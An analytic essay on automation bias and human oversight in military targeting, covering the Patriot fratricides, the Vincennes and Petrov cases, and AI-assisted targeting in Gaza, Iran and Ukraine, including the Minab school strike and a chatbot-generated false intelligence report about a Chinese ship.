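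After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to prevent a repeat by having Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before a missile was fired, but the software stayed in automatic mode. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and studied the shootings at a general's request.

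Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the software was in automatic mode, which fired any launcher that was ready, and the first available one launched an interceptor. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

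According to Hawley, the tactical director had not yet decided to fire, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This differs from the usual picture of an officer who accepts a machine's recommendation without checking it. Automatic mode gave the machine standing authority to fire, which the standby order only suspended. It would have helped to ask what would happen when the launchers were ready, but that question is harder to remember during an apparent missile attack than in a classroom.

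An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The case resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Hawley traces the problem to well before the war, when engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

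That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control every step of an interception. Hawley writes that the Army came home complacent, then reduced its crews' experience and shortened their training. He had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is defending his own prediction, but a member of the Army's later investigating team agreed that he had foreseen what happened.

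If Hawley is right, Patriot crews relied too much on the system because the Army had taught them to do so as correct procedure, and how any one crew felt that night had little to do with it. He concludes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. Better-rested soldiers with the same training might well have fired at the Tornado too.

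Hawley also gives a rare count of Patriot engagements. In the 2003 war, two of the system's 11 ballistic-missile engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. This rate covers only the occasions when a battery fired and leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews and computers correctly ignored, so it is not the chance that Patriot would misclassify a given aircraft. It does show that crews had more reason to doubt a decision to fire than their training suggested.

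After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that training was not much longer and crews still moved on before they were proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

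### Army and Navy practice

The US Navy's ships have a comparable system called Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services used them, to show that an organisation's rules can encourage or discourage overreliance on much the same technology.

| What the machine does | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a track as friend, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Separate sets of rules, which the crew can turn on one at a time |
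| Picks out threats for the crew to engage | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless someone stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

The Army and Navy differed mainly in what they treated as normal. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because crews have so little time to stop a ballistic missile. The Navy had several trained sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system could do it for them, and warned in its training material that parts of Aegis could fail.

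The comparison shows that a service can choose how much authority to give a machine. It is weaker evidence about which choice is safer, because it rests on very few accidents and the two services did different jobs. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that neither approach prevents mishaps.

The quoted Navy manual is also from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. According to the manual, the equipment for querying aircraft may be faulty, but sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A crew could distrust the equipment, as the manual advises, and still follow its rule and shoot down a friendly aircraft whose own equipment had failed, as the Tornado's had.

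### What Aegis showed on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Aegis recorded the aircraft's climb but could not identify types of aircraft. Crowe wrote in his review that Aegis's makers had never advertised that it could. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The investigation therefore supports only part of Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's claim that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one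 climbing from take-off.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or later remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to electronic queries | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 |
| Altitude in the last minute | Rising from about 10,500 to over 12,000 feet | Falling, with memories of 6,000 to 8,000 feet at launch |
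| Speed in the last minute | About 380 knots | Increasing, with two memories of 445 to 450 knots |

The Mode III code was the one the tower at Bandar Abbas had assigned to the flight. It suggested an airliner but did not prove it, because, as Crowe noted, an attacker could use the same mode as a disguise.

Crew members labelled the aircraft hostile. A sailor first entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing instruction for flights from Iran. An operator querying the aircraft from a separate device then briefly saw the Mode II code and announced an F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. None of the system's automatic alerts went off during the engagement, so Aegis did not identify the aircraft as either an airliner or a threat.

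The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The device queried whatever was within a set range, and the operator had to move that range by hand to follow a climbing aircraft. If he left the range set over the airfield, atmospheric conditions that day could have carried back another aircraft's reply. The Vincennes crew ignored other instrument readings, but accepting this one was closer to overreliance than to distrust.

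The officers' consoles displayed the aircraft's altitude as a number, but the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show it. In the last half minute or so before the captain decided, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed this on. The console directly in front of him showed the correct altitude, and two glances a few seconds apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

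The adviser trusted a colleague's shout from across the room instead of checking the machine's data himself. He did not reject the data, so this was not algorithm aversion. His behaviour was much closer to that of the effort-saving pilots in the early automation studies, except that he relied on a colleague rather than a machine.

### Why nobody corrected the error

General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the petty officer's false reports most likely came from fatigue, stress and the tension of combat. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty called in suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject or misperceive information that does not fit. The crew had been warned of a possible attack over the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The crew had never been in combat before, one of the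 ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks.

The scenario explanation is plausible but hard to prove. The medical experts arrived after the hearings had ended, and Crist named fatigue without saying how long anyone had been awake. Investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had displayed on their own consoles. Some witnesses' memories may also have come from after the shooting. Two sailors remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but Aegis did not record that altitude until the missiles had hit.

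A confusing numbering system may have contributed to the error. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, while a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had given it 4131. The system merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that track for about five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that two of the crew remembered for the airliner. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if sailors were reading another aircraft's figures under the airliner's old number, the error would owe more to the system's design and less to stress.

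The captain, Will Rogers, had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, and that officer's replacement had qualified only through on-the-job training. Crist wrote that this change weakened the air-defence team under stress and removed a second check on what the captain heard. The data tapes show the replacement repeatedly pressing the wrong buttons as he tried to prepare the launch. The episode gives limited support to the idea that newcomers make a crew more vulnerable, though his failing was that he missed a colleague's mistake, and he does not seem to have trusted the machine too much.

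Rogers had the authority to fire. He told his superiors that he intended to engage an F-14 at 20 miles, and they agreed but told him to warn it first. At 20 miles he held his fire because his ship had detected no radar signals confirming that the contact was a fighter. The warnings went unanswered. Meanwhile an officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. By then Rogers was dividing his attention between the aircraft and the gunboats, and Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

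His reviewers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely. He argued that even without the F-14 label or the reports of a descent, the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact from a military airfield, flying straight at a ship in a gunfight and ignoring warnings. Crist thought the adviser's last report that the airliner was descending may have been pivotal.

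The firing threshold calculated earlier, F / (F + R), helps explain why both views are reasonable. A captain who holds fire may lose his own crew. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked another American warship, USS Stark, in 1987, new rules stressed that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. If the blame for a wrong strike (F) is 100 and the blame for wrongly holding fire (R) is 400, Rogers should fire at anything he thinks more than 20 per cent likely to be an attacker. Suppose the other signs put that chance at 40 per cent. He would still fire if a correct report that the aircraft was climbing lowered the chance to 30 per cent, but not if it lowered the chance to 15. These numbers are invented, so we cannot use them to determine what Rogers would have done, but they show how responsibility for his own sailors could lead him to shoot at an aircraft he thought was probably harmless.

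A second crew, aboard the frigate Sides, was watching the same aircraft, which allows a comparison that accident reports usually lack. One of its sailors read the altitude and the code and judged the aircraft to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling aboard the Sides about a commercial aircraft, though the officer in charge of its weapons did not recall hearing the report. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His crew was under less strain, but also in less danger, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards it. Either difference could explain the calmer judgement.

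The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a memorandum in another copy of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The tactical director in Iraq had a smaller share in the decision to fire, yet an Army board recommended a reprimand. Other officers would learn little from these two cases about whether they would be punished for failing to check.

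### Petrov's false alarm

In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly doubted a computer warning of an American missile launch. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes the setting. The Soviet Union had deployed a satellite system called Oko to watch for American launches. Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight on 26 September, Oko reported a launch from the United States.

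Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, soon had five missiles on his screen. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In interviews years later, he explained that he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had so many more. Ground radars had also shown nothing, and he thought the satellite system was new and unreliable. He admitted, however, that he had not been sure. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

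Petrov's reasoning was good even if Oko was quite reliable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, that Oko would certainly detect one, and that it gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. False alarms are then about ten times as likely as attacks, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 1 in 11. Now suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 500. Petrov relied on more than instinct, because he used knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the satellites did not provide.

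It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He could report an attack but not order a response. His warning would have had to pass through the high command to the political leadership, and officers could have noticed that ground radars had detected nothing. Russia's mission to the United Nations later argued that no country would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. But Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide, in a year when they feared an attack, and a confident report from the warning centre would have made caution harder.

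Petrov's case shows that a person under great stress can sensibly override a machine, but not how often people do. He is famous because he was right. An officer who dismissed a true warning for equally good reasons would look reckless, and one who dismissed a false alarm that stayed secret would be unknown.

### Opposite mistakes under the same strain

The Patriot crew that accepted a wrong classification, the Vincennes team that overlooked correct altitude data, and Petrov, who rejected a false warning, were all under stress. Stress alone therefore does not always push people towards trusting machines. These cases are not enough to measure its effect, because they became known for their outcomes and the crews differed in training, equipment and available time.

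People's expectations seem to explain the cases better. The Patriot crew had trained for incoming missiles, and the computer showed them one. The Vincennes crew expected an attack and overlooked figures that contradicted this. Petrov expected a real attack to be much larger than the five missiles on his screen. Strain may make people hold on to their expectations, whether or not the machine's output supports them. Relying on expectation is no remedy in itself, since it helped Petrov but misled the Vincennes crew.

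Researchers could test the idea in an air-defence simulator. They would tell some crews to expect an attack and others to expect civilian traffic, vary whether the machine was right, and put half the crews under stress. If stress only increases reliance on machines, stressed crews should follow more wrong recommendations than unstressed crews, whichever briefing they received. If stress strengthens expectations, stressed crews should follow more wrong recommendations that match their briefing and reject more correct ones that contradict it.

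The second result implies that the evening intelligence briefing would matter as much to the brigade commander as the targeting software. If her staff had told her that rocket launchers were moving into the area that night, she would expect one under the trees before the software labelled it. She would be least likely to send the drone when the briefing and the software were wrong in the same way.

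## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Very few system records of AI-assisted strikes in Gaza and Iran are public, whereas investigators of the Vincennes shooting had the ship's data tapes. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who quote soldiers and officials, usually without naming them, and from statements by armed forces and software companies with reputations to protect. This evidence leaves little doubt that people approved targets quickly with the help of software, but it shows much less clearly whether they trusted the software too much.

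### From data to strike

Targeting software combines satellite images, radar, reports from informants and other intelligence. According to Washington Post reporting that Gupta summarises, the main American system, the Maven Smart System, has also suggested targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. People then check the suggestions, and a commander decides whether to strike. American doctrine includes target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this step as optional.

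Fixed targets get a longer review than moving ones. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for a "deliberate" target, such as a barracks. Analysts find it in advance and add it to a list maintained by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East. Military lawyers examine the list. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check the target again. If something seems wrong, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The brigade commander's launcher gets none of this review, because nobody knew about it an hour ago and it may leave in ten minutes. According to Albergotti, the American military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets like this launcher.

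By the time an officer approves a strike, other people have already decided how to classify the building in a database, what confidence score the software requires to list a target, and how many targets the staff should process each day. If any of these decisions is bad, a careful officer can approve a wrong strike without over-relying on the software.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Kahn and colleagues write that the Israeli military used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. The best-known criticism came from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. According to the summary in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Israeli personnel early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. *AI Warfare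 Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), which calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons, repeats the claim that reviewers in Gaza spent only seconds on each target.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify people as terrorists and describes its systems as tools for analysts, who it says must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, conclude that the claim of seconds-long reviews was "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. They make this point in a footnote and set the wider controversy aside, so they add little evidence of their own. The original account relied on insiders' descriptions of what they had done, and the insiders could not say how typical that was.

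A commander's choice of cut-off can affect civilians more than how carefully analysts check the list, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software scores people by how closely they resemble known fighters. With a strict cut-off, it lists 1,000 people, 20 of them civilians. With a looser one, it lists 3,000, of whom 300 are civilians, an error rate of 10 per cent. If analysts catch half the mistakes on the longer list, 150 civilians remain on it, compared with 20 on the shorter list if analysts catch none.

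Both explanations could be true. The looser cut-off triples the number of names, so the same analysts have a third of the time for each. Reviews could then last seconds because a commander chose a low threshold, even if the analysts did not much trust the software. A commander who knowingly accepts one error in ten has decided how many civilians she is willing to kill by mistake. That is a deliberate choice rather than automation bias, and she should have to defend it.

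Some Israeli officers have described an emotional distance that may have made it easier to approve strikes, but an officer who feels distant can still check a strike carefully.

### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, which runs on Palantir software. Within a month they had struck 13,000.

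The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information quickly while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. His statement does not establish how carefully they used that authority.

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true if one person made every decision in turn without a break. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have nearly 29 minutes per target, and under the usual process, staff would already have reviewed the fixed targets.

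The pace matters more as a staffing problem. If a proper review takes one person half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or about 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. With only 30 people, the average review falls to about 14 minutes. Outsiders cannot estimate review time from the number of strikes without knowing how many people reviewed targets that day.

Reports also differ on how much AI contributed. The Decoder wrote that Claude, a large language model built into Maven by then, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference affects how much work remains for a human, who may only have to approve a ranked target but still has to decide whether a point of interest is a target.

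### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By the time of the strike it had its own walls, entrances and playground, but the American target database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the database. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input.

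In March, current and former officials mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found heavy dependence on AI to be a contributing factor, along with faulty intelligence and old images. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

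The two accounts are compatible, because staff can rely too much on a machine that did not choose the target. If they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was current, they made an omission error. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Gupta cites a former senior defence official who, in the Washington Post, cautioned against assuming that Maven had nominated the site, since it had probably been on American target lists for years.

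Palantir, which has an obvious interest in avoiding blame, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the company describes Maven's role accurately, the staff relied on a check that the system was not performing. According to the Hindustan Times account, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

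Haste probably contributed too. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

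These findings come from anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame another office or the software. A US official told CNN that independent investigators had given CENTCOM their findings in April, and attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published the investigation and described it as ongoing, but other officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and one other site. That conclusion does not settle how staff used Maven.

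*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with earlier American errors in Afghanistan. A strike on a medical facility in 2015 killed at least 42 people, and a strike on misidentified people in 2021 killed ten civilians. The comparison is a useful warning against blaming AI for every mistake in an AI-assisted war, but software can still increase the number of mistakes by letting staff prepare more strikes, even if each strike is no riskier. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, 13,000 strikes will include about 13 mistakes. If staff could prepare only 2,000 strikes in the same time, they would make about two.

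### A false report about a Chinese ship

A second case from the same war involved a chatbot and an intelligence report. CNN reported it in September 2026, citing four anonymous sources, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises it in detail. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

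The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

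Keating writes that nobody outside knows how the officials eventually discovered the error. A routine second review before American forces board a foreign ship may have caught it, in which case the procedure worked, though very late. But if it was caught only because one officer happened to feel uneasy, the next false report might get through.

Keating sees this as a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have used the chatbot's conclusion instead of searching properly. It fits the officers who received the report less well, because they may have thought they were relying on a colleague. The report's standard format removed a reason for doubt, since readers who do not know a claim came from a chatbot cannot adjust for the chatbot's weaknesses. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating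 that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

News reports disagree about where the blame lies. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Ynetnews attributes it to the chatbot. Blame may also be hard to place inside the government. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that American agencies use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying their output.

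The last-minute check is consistent with the idea that people look harder when the consequences are grave, in this case a possible armed confrontation with China. But it is weak evidence, because a false report that nobody questioned would still be taken for good intelligence.

### Ukraine and the military case for speed

Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine and search battlefield sensor data and to recommend actions, according to Kahn and colleagues. There is little evidence of how much Ukrainian officers rely on those recommendations. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thinks Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer knows the technology, but this opinion doesn't show how often officers in Ukraine accept bad advice. Witnesses at a congressional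 hearing in Washington in September 2026 argued more broadly that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Armed forces want speed for good reasons. If targeting takes an hour, they can't hit a launcher that leaves after ten minutes, and it may kill people from its next position. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. They also write that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A smaller staff is easier to hide and protect, and some of the people it frees could check targets.

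But fast strikes are not always worth making. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In the War on the Rocks essay's example, an army could lawfully kill a commander in a crowded area, but he is secretly discussing a ceasefire. Targeting software can find him without helping anyone decide whether killing him is wise.

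AI could also have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search might have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The War on the Rocks essay goes further and recommends having a separate AI system argue against each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

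Such checks help only if people keep checking too. Suppose ten targets on a list are no longer military and reviewers catch nine of them. A new tool catches 80 per cent. If reviewers work as before and their misses are independent of the tool's, the expected number of remaining mistakes falls from one to 0.2. If they stop checking because the tool already has, it rises to two. The improvement would be smaller if the tool and the reviewers relied on the same old photographs, because they would then tend to miss the same schools.

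### Three explanations that look alike

Suppose the brigade commander approves the strike beside the farm after 20 seconds, and the vehicle turns out to be a lorry. An outsider could fairly say that she trusted the machine too much, which is called automation bias, if she had time to send a free drone and read a sentry's report of a farm lorry but accepted the software's label without doing either.

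Her headquarters could instead have ordered her to strike anything the software classed as a launcher with at least 90 per cent confidence, and to clear 60 targets before dawn. She might doubt the software and still approve a strike, because other people set the threshold and the pace. The experiments on time pressure suggest that haste could make her rely on the software more in some tasks, but she could also approve the same strikes simply because she was obeying the order.

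The software could also have hidden the alternative. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is named for workflows in which AI determines which options reach the commander. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. In the triage trap, the commander can only approve or reject the one option on the screen.

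Suppose the software calculates a 55 per cent chance that an object is a rocket launcher and a 35 per cent chance that it is a farm lorry, but displays only the words "rocket launcher". In the earlier calculation, an officer without a machine needed to be more than 71 per cent sure before firing. If this commander uses the same threshold and sees both figures, she will hold fire or send the drone. If she sees only the label, she may assume that the calculated chance of a launcher is close to 100 per cent.

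Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras for a person who was trying to slip away. The person lowered his head and wore a simple disguise, so the system gave the feed showing him a low priority. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage, but only after another sensor suggested that he had left. A commander may need a similar independent source to discover that the software has ranked something important too low. An enemy can also exploit the ranking, and Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real weapons.

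Talbert uses the reporting on Lavender to illustrate the triage trap, while Kahn and colleagues stress the thresholds that commanders accepted. Minab is also hard to classify. If staff trusted Maven to find old intelligence, they overrelied on it, but the order for a rapid assault also left them less time to look. The analyst's note never reached them, which resembles the triage trap, although the cause was an old database, not filtering by AI. In the case of the Chinese ship, automation bias best describes what the analyst did, but the officers who read the report had lost sight of how the analyst had produced it.

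### What logs could reveal

Good records could distinguish these explanations much better than interviews after the event. Officers may not remember what was on their screens, and they have reason to describe their own checks generously. If one explanation accounts for most of the errors, the records should look roughly like this:

| Record | Automation bias | Ordered pace or threshold | Triage trap |
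|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the screen | Signs of a mistake were available | Signs of a mistake may have been available | The software had considered options that it did not display |
| Time spent and evidence opened | Varies between officers with the same workload | Short for most officers under the same order | May be thorough |
| Change over time | Checking declines after a long run of correct advice | Checking drops when the order arrives | Errors change when designers alter the ranking or display |
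| Orders in force | Allowed time to check | Set a quota, deadline or confidence level | May not have limited checking |

This comparison requires the software's internal ranking. A recording of the commander's screen would show that she had only one option, but not whether the software had rejected others or never found them. Investigators would also need the database as it was when the software made its recommendation, since an entry corrected after the strike would make that recommendation look inexplicable.

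Logs would have to cover correct recommendations and refusals as well as errors, because accident reports alone cannot measure risk. An officer who approves every target within 20 seconds will look careless after a wrong strike, even if the software had given her excellent advice all month. It would be fairer to compare her with colleagues who had the same software, orders and workload. Even then, a log can show that she had a photograph open for 15 seconds, but not whether she thought about it.

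Some armed forces may lack even basic records of AI's role in strikes. Hehir writes that when critics pressed the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. The War on the Rocks essay contrasts opaque AI recommendations with a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can reconstruct why software recommended a target, a similar review will miss part of the cause.

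To test whether strain affects how officers check recommendations, researchers would have to link these logs to duty rosters and personnel files. They could then compare the same officer's checks after six hours' sleep and after two, under the same orders. They could also test whether officers accepted more wrong recommendations in their first month in post than they did a year later.

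## Turnover among senior officers

Suppose a brigade commander sends a drone to check a target and finds that her targeting software mistakes farm lorries under netting for launchers. She stops the strike, but a few months later she moves to another post. Her successor doesn't know about the error and approves a strike on the next lorry that the software labels a launcher with high confidence.

Turnover causes overreliance in this way only if the departing commander knew about the fault and left without passing that knowledge on. Her successor must also have no other way of telling when the software is wrong, and must accept its recommendation anyway. Personnel records can show that a new commander took over, but not whether these conditions were met.

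### How long it takes to see a machine fail

An officer who never saw the software fail takes no knowledge of its faults with her when she leaves. How long she needs to see a failure depends on how often she uses the software. Suppose, for illustration, that it is wrong once in 20 recommendations and that she finds out about one error in five, because nobody inspects most of the places her guns have hit. On average she then discovers one error per 100 recommendations. If the errors are independent, her chance of discovering at least one during her tour is as follows.

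| Length of tour | One recommendation a week | Ten recommendations a week |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 41% | Over 99% |
| Two years | 65% | Over 99% |
| Four years | 88% | Over 99% |

Turnover probably matters less for software that a headquarters uses every day, because a newcomer will probably see it fail within a few months. It probably matters more for tools that officers seldom use in earnest, such as missile-warning systems or campaign-planning software. However, an officer who sees an error may not learn its cause, and a software update can make even a long-serving officer's knowledge out of date.

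### Rotation, dismissal and loss in war

In a routine rotation, everyone knows the date in advance, so the outgoing commander can brief her successor, and most of her staff stay. A political dismissal can come overnight and may also remove her close associates. If she dies in battle, there is no handover, and the same missile may kill the people who could have passed on what she knew.

Whether people leave together can matter more than how many leave. Suppose six staff officers saw the software mistake a lorry for a launcher, and each has an even chance of leaving within a year. The chance that all six will be gone by then is 1 in 64 if they leave independently, but 1 in 2 if they stay or leave as a group.

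The most senior American officers normally serve four years, but several have recently served much less. CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out* reports that President Trump fired General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, after 16 months. General Randy George became the Army's chief of staff in September 2023 and would typically have stayed until 2027, but he had to retire in April 2026, during the war with Iran, according to TRT World's *Here's how Pete Hegseth sent a seismic shock across US military*. Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026) reports that the Air Force's chief of staff left after two years.

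Estimates of how many senior officers have left depend on what journalists count. The New York Times' *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation* (2025) reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired or sidelined at least two dozen generals and admirals in nine months, which was without precedent in recent decades. Axios' *The other regime change* (2026) listed 13 officers who had been removed or had retired by April. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) reported that Hegseth and Trump had fired or pushed into retirement more than two dozen officers.

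Hegseth claimed a good deal more when he told troops that month that the Pentagon had fired 10 per cent of its generals and admirals and abolished another 10 per cent of their posts. But Vanguard cites Pentagon figures showing that the number of generals and admirals rose from 831 in May 2025 to 851 in July 2026. A 20 per cent cut would have left about 665. The services have until 1 January to finish the cut, so much of it may still be to come.

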